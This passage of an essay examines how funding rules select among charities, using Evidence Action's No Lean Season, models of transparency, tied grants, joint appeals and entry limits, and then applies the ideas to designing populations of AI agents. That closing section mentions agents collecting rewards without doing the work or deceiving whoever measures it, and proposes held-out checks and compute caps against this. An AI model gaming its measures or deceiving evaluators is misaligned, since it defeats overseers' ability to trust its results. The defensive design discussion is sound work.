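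GiveWell then asked Evidence Action to move the leftover money that GiveWell had directed to No Lean Season into the charity's deworming program. It also planned to recommend that Good Ventures cut its next deworming grant by the same amount, so Evidence Action would not gain from the move. GiveWell wrote that Evidence Action's openness had increased its confidence in the charity, and it continued to recommend the deworming program. Another funder, Open Philanthropy, had granted Evidence Action over $96 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Evidence Action*, though that total includes grants made before No Lean Season closed.

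These funders moved money away from a failing program without punishing the charity for testing it. That was easier because Evidence Action had other programs. A charity with only one program would have faced closure if it published the same result, which would have given it a strong reason never to run the trial. GiveWell said that very few of the hundreds of charities it had dealt with had tested themselves so rigorously. If funders drop charities that report failure and keep those that never test their programs, the charities that survive will tend to be those that don't test. A funder could reduce the penalty for reporting failure by promising in advance to pay staff while they close a failed program or design its successor.

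### When transparency drives out a mission

More information for donors can also remove good missions along with bad management. Aldashev, Jaimovich and Verdier show how in their model of transparency. Each nonprofit has a different mission, and its founder cares only about what the project achieves. The founder hires a local partner, who misuses a fraction 1 − *m* of the project's money, where *m* is how closely the founder monitors the work. Full monitoring costs 1 at half of the nonprofits and *k* at the other half, perhaps because they work in remote places. A nonprofit that receives *D* and has monitoring cost *v* gets

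$$(D-vm)\,m$$

to its mission, and its output is the square root of that amount. Founders learn their monitoring cost only after they start. New nonprofits enter until average output is 1, which is just enough to make founding one worthwhile.

If donors can't see monitoring, every nonprofit receives the same amount, and a founder's best level of monitoring is *m* = *D*/(2*v*), up to a maximum of 1. A founder with high monitoring costs accepts some misuse because preventing it would cost more than it saves. If donors can see monitoring, they give in proportion to it. More monitoring brings in more money and also protects more of it, so each founder monitors either fully or not at all. A nonprofit that doesn't monitor gets no donations and gives up its mission.

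The table works out the model's formulas for 1,000 donors who each give 1.

| *k* | Active nonprofits, hidden → visible | Total output, hidden → visible | Change in donors' well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 424 → 390 | 424 → 390 | +16% |
| 4 | 366 → 246 | 366 → 246 | About 0 |
| 5 | 350 → 200 | 350 → 200 | −11% |
| 6 | 339 → 200 | 339 → 400 | −5% |
| 10 | 310 → 200 | 310 → 400 | +11% |

Up to *k* = 5, every founder who starts a nonprofit stays active and monitors fully. Much of this monitoring serves only to attract donors from other nonprofits, and since total donations are fixed, the extra cost reduces output. Above 5, half the founders give up. The others must then produce 2 each to bring the average to 1, and each needs a donation of 5 to do so, since √(5 − 1) = 2. A nonprofit with a monitoring cost above 5 couldn't pay for full monitoring even with its whole donation.

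Donors are worse off with transparency when *k* is between about 4 and 7, and the loss of variety is greatest at 5. Few missions disappear when costs differ less. If costs differ much more, the expensive missions achieve little even when monitoring is hidden; at *k* = 10, their local partners misuse 84% of the money left after monitoring costs.

The loss to donors depends on how much they value variety. In this model, doubling the number of nonprofits doubles the value of a donor's likely best match. If doubling that value took four times as many nonprofits, donors would be better off with transparency at every cost difference, given the same numbers of nonprofits. The loss of output at low *k* would remain because it comes from the nonprofits' spending, not from donors' tastes.

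Something similar could happen within a single mission. Suppose some tutoring charities work in a city and others in distant villages, where each inspection takes two days. If donors reward closely monitored charities, misuse falls, and this appears in the Price equation as selection for good management. But the village children may lose their tutors because the charities that serve them are harder to monitor.

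Aldashev and colleagues still favor transparency, but they would reserve public money for work that is costly to monitor, such as empowering minorities or long-term reconstruction. That money could also protect badly run charities in these fields. Paying for the inspections would address the problem more directly, because it lowers *k* without guaranteeing anyone's income.

### Grants tied to specified uses

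A funder can also specify what a grant must pay for, such as tutors' wages or a school building. *Competition, Contractibility, and the Market for Donors to Nonprofits* (Castaneda, Garen and Thornton, 2008) models charities whose donors can enforce only part of such an agreement. In the model, competition for donors reduces the fraction of donations that managers spend on their own comfort but increases the fraction they spend on promotion. Both effects are stronger when donors can specify more of the spending.

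Their data on nonprofits in different metropolitan areas fit these predictions. They couldn't observe the agreements, so they used the importance of tangible assets, which donors can easily see, as a proxy. The results suggest that tied grants are a better remedy for waste than for drift toward growth, since a manager who can no longer buy a fine office may hire another fundraiser instead.

Restricting a grant to one program may change little if the charity has other money. Suppose a charity spends $850,000 of its $1 million budget on tutoring and receives another $100,000 that it may spend only on tutoring. It can pay tutors with the grant and move $100,000 of its own money to fundraising. Tutoring still gets $850,000, now 77% of a larger budget, and the charity has kept every term of the grant. To prevent this, the funder has to set a condition on total tutoring spending. That condition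 works only if the charity can't relabel other costs as tutoring, and it doesn't measure whether the children learn.

### Joint fundraising

Charities that run one appeal together have less reason to spend money taking donors from each other, so joint fundraising lowers *c*. The United Way in the United States does this, and British and Dutch aid groups have held joint appeals after disasters. But these agreements are hard to keep. On December 21, 1984, during the Ethiopian famine, World Vision broadcast a television appeal across Australia. According to an account that Aldashev, Marini and Verdier quote, this broke an explicit understanding with the Australian Council of Churches, which had its own Christmas appeal. By 1989 World Vision was the largest voluntary agency in the country.

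Their model, in which output requires both funds and time, shows when a charity gains by leaving. In an example with four charities, each charity's funds are proportional to its own fundraising time minus a fraction *h* of its rivals' fundraising time. The table gives each charity's output as a percentage of its output when all four cooperate.

| | *h* = 0.1 | *h* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| All four cooperate | 100 | 100 |
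| All four compete | 97 | 64 |
| One leaves: output of the leaver | 101 | 93 |
| One leaves: output of each of the other three | 98 | 77 |

If *h* is below about 0.19, a charity that cares about its output does better by leaving the joint appeal while the other three stay together. Above that level, the other three increase their own fundraising so much that the charity does worse by leaving. Joint appeals should therefore last longest where charities take the most from each other, as they probably do when they are all raising money for the same disaster.

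A charity that cares about growth would leave the agreement in both cases. When *h* is 0.25, leaving reduces its output by 7% but increases its funds by 93%, because it spends 76% of its time on fundraising instead of 50%. The charities that stay gain only 24% in funds. An agreement that is safe among charities devoted to the mission can therefore fail if even one member cares about growth.

Aldashev and colleagues find that the full agreement is stable if one member's exit dissolves it for everyone. This threat is hard to believe, though, because the three remaining charities do better together (77) than apart (64), and the expectation that they will stay together makes leaving attractive. Another solution is to let members leave only if a majority leaves together, but this would need a contract that a court would enforce against a single charity.

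Ordinary grants don't give organizations a reason to stay. A matching grant, for example, makes staying and leaving more valuable by the same proportion. A grant available only to members would give them a reason to stay, but a group that controlled access to it could exclude newcomers.

### Limits on entry

A regulator could instead reduce competition by limiting the number of charities. *Fundraising and optimal policy rules* (Mungan and Yörük, 2009) models a regulator that first controls entry and then taxes or subsidizes fundraising. In the model, each donor gives a fixed amount to the charity whose aims seem closest to her own. Suppose a donor gives $20, a letter costs $2, and two charities seem equally close to her aims. Each charity expects $10 from sending a letter, so both send one, and $16 is left for services.

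An $8 tax on each letter raises its cost to $10. A charity then no longer gains by writing to a household that a closer charity also contacts, so most households get one letter. If the regulator returns the tax to the charities, $18 of the $20 is left for services. Where fundraising is so expensive that too few charities enter, the regulator would subsidize it and charge entry fees to cover the cost. In this model, unlike some earlier ones, a single charity isn't always best. Several are better if founding a charity and contacting donors are cheap enough, since donors differ in what they want to support.

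The benefit of limiting entry depends on whether total donations can grow. Aldashev and Verdier find in *NGO Competition and the Markets for Development Donations* that free entry usually produces too many aid groups if the total is fixed. If the total can grow, too few groups may enter even without a limit. In the experiment in *Is Charitable Giving a Zero-Sum Game?*, people who could choose among more charities gave less to each but more in total. Limiting entry could therefore reduce total giving.

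A moderate limit, such as one that reduces twenty organizations to ten, might not reduce competition much. Gayle, Harrison and Thornton find in *Entry, donor market size, and competitive conduct among nonprofit firms* that local donor markets generally become competitive once they have about five nonprofits of the same kind.

Entry limits also protect the charities already in the field, including any that have drifted. The frustrated tutor who would have founded a frugal rival can't. This would be less of a problem if the limit expired every few years and newcomers and existing charities then applied on equal terms, but the charities would then compete for the regulator's favor.

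### Legal locks and closing dates

The most common legal safeguard is nonprofit status. Aldashev and colleagues cite Glaeser and Shleifer's (2001) argument that this status lets founders commit to limiting the diversion of funds, which reassures donors who can't check results. But many studies find misuse of funds, especially among local partners.

A ban on distributing profits stops owners from taking the money, but it doesn't stop managers from spending it on growth. A lock on the mission gives more protection, particularly if someone outside the organization must approve any change. The attorneys general had that kind of power over OpenAI, but OpenAI still removed the caps on investors' profits.

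Locks limit how an organization adapts, but they don't change the selection among organizations. If a locked organization grows more slowly than its unlocked rivals, its share of the field will shrink even though it keeps its mission. A lock can also preserve a mission that nobody needs any more, as a strict lock would have done at the polio charity after the vaccine was introduced.

A fixed closing date limits how long differences in growth can build up. After 20 years, the fund that reinvested everything would be only 2.2 times as large as the one that spent 4% a year. If both had to spend all their money by then, the saver would have to show what it had been saving for. But a closing date would also force a good charity to stop while people still needed it, and its staff might leave early or rush to spend the last of the money. The date also changes little if the same managers can start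 a successor and bring their donors along.

A closing condition depends on results instead of time. Karen Levy of Evidence Action told WJCT (2019) that the charity tested its programs at every stage, and that if one had no impact, "then we'll shut it down." Such a promise leaves a lot of discretion, as happened with No Lean Season. After the bad trial, the program ran for another season with a revised design, and it had more than two years of funding left. Another attempt was reasonable because staff might have been able to fix the cause of the failure, but a less candid charity could keep finding reasons to try again. A firmer condition would name the measure, the minimum result, the number of attempts and an outsider who decides whether the program has met it.

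### Designing a population of AI agents

Donors choose which organizations to fund. The designer of a population of AI agents also chooses what each copy contains, which measure is used to select agents for copying, and when copying stops.

A designer can put the same mission statement in every copy, let other instructions vary, and leave out the notes of earlier agents, since these can pass on drift. Leaving out the notes also discards useful experience. The designer could instead pass on only facts that someone has checked, such as which explanations helped pupils, and not the record of past decisions.

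A designer can also reduce *c* directly by giving every agent the same computing power for the mission, so that appeals for more bring no growth. This removes most of the competition for resources, but copying can still favor agents that do the work well.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose building whole markets around a shared mission, such as dealing with pandemics or climate change. Agents would trade in a currency made for the purpose, and credit for a good result would pass back to every agent that contributed. If one agent taught a pupil with a second agent's lesson plan, and that plan used a third agent's test questions, all three would earn credit when the pupil learned to read. In principle, this would reward useful work that the final customer never sees.

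It also makes the definition of a good result extremely important. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents may collect rewards without doing the work, or deceive whoever measures it. A designer can guard against this by using one measure to choose which agents to copy and regularly checking them on another that never affects that choice. In the tutoring market, copying might depend on weekly quiz scores, while an examiner tests a random sample of pupils on new material. If quiz scores rise but the examiner's scores don't, copying should stop until someone finds out why.

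The rewards also become less effective if agents can earn money elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues call a market "permeable" when it and the human economy can affect each other. Suppose the designer's reward is still 20% and serving pupils reduces an agent's growth by 5%, but an agent that neglects them can add another 10% to its growth by selling advertising. Serving pupils then means giving up 15% growth, and the accuracy needed rises from 62.5% to 87.5%. Tomašev and colleagues point out that sealing the market completely would make it useless, because agents must deal with people to do anything for them. A designer could still let agents buy supplies outside the market but forbid them to spend outside income on computing power or copies.

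To stop copying, the designer needs to know which agents exist. Tomašev and colleagues suggest digital credentials that record what an agent has done and that a regulator can revoke, possibly with a law against dealing with unregistered agents. If every agent gets an equal budget, an operator could register a thousand copies and collect a thousand budgets. Giving budgets to verified people or organizations instead avoids this. Capping the computing power one lineage may hold would also keep a single successful founder from taking over the population before anyone has checked its work, as happened in most runs of the arithmetic market that charged for tokens.

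Nobody has tested such a market at scale, and governments' attempts to organize economies around missions have often disappointed. Tomašev and colleagues list criticisms, including that officials define missions too simply, pick winners in advance and harm other goals. A market of agents would have the same problems, and the agents would act on a bad definition much faster. It would be safer to begin with a small population, a mission whose results people can check, and a fixed date on which copying ends unless someone renews it.

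### Signs that a rule is failing

A funder or designer should look into any of these:

- The figure that decides funding improves, but an independent measure of results does not.
- For several years, organizations with better results have grown more slowly than the rest.
- Fundraising costs rise while total donations stay about the same.
- Hard-to-reach clients, or places that are expensive to inspect, disappear from the field while its average results improve.
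- No organization ever reports a failed program, or those that do lose more money than those that never test.
- Members that leave a joint appeal outgrow the ones that stay.
- The same organizations receive the money year after year, and no newcomer has a realistic chance of replacing them.
- AI agents earn more from outside the mission than from it, or most of them descend from one founder.
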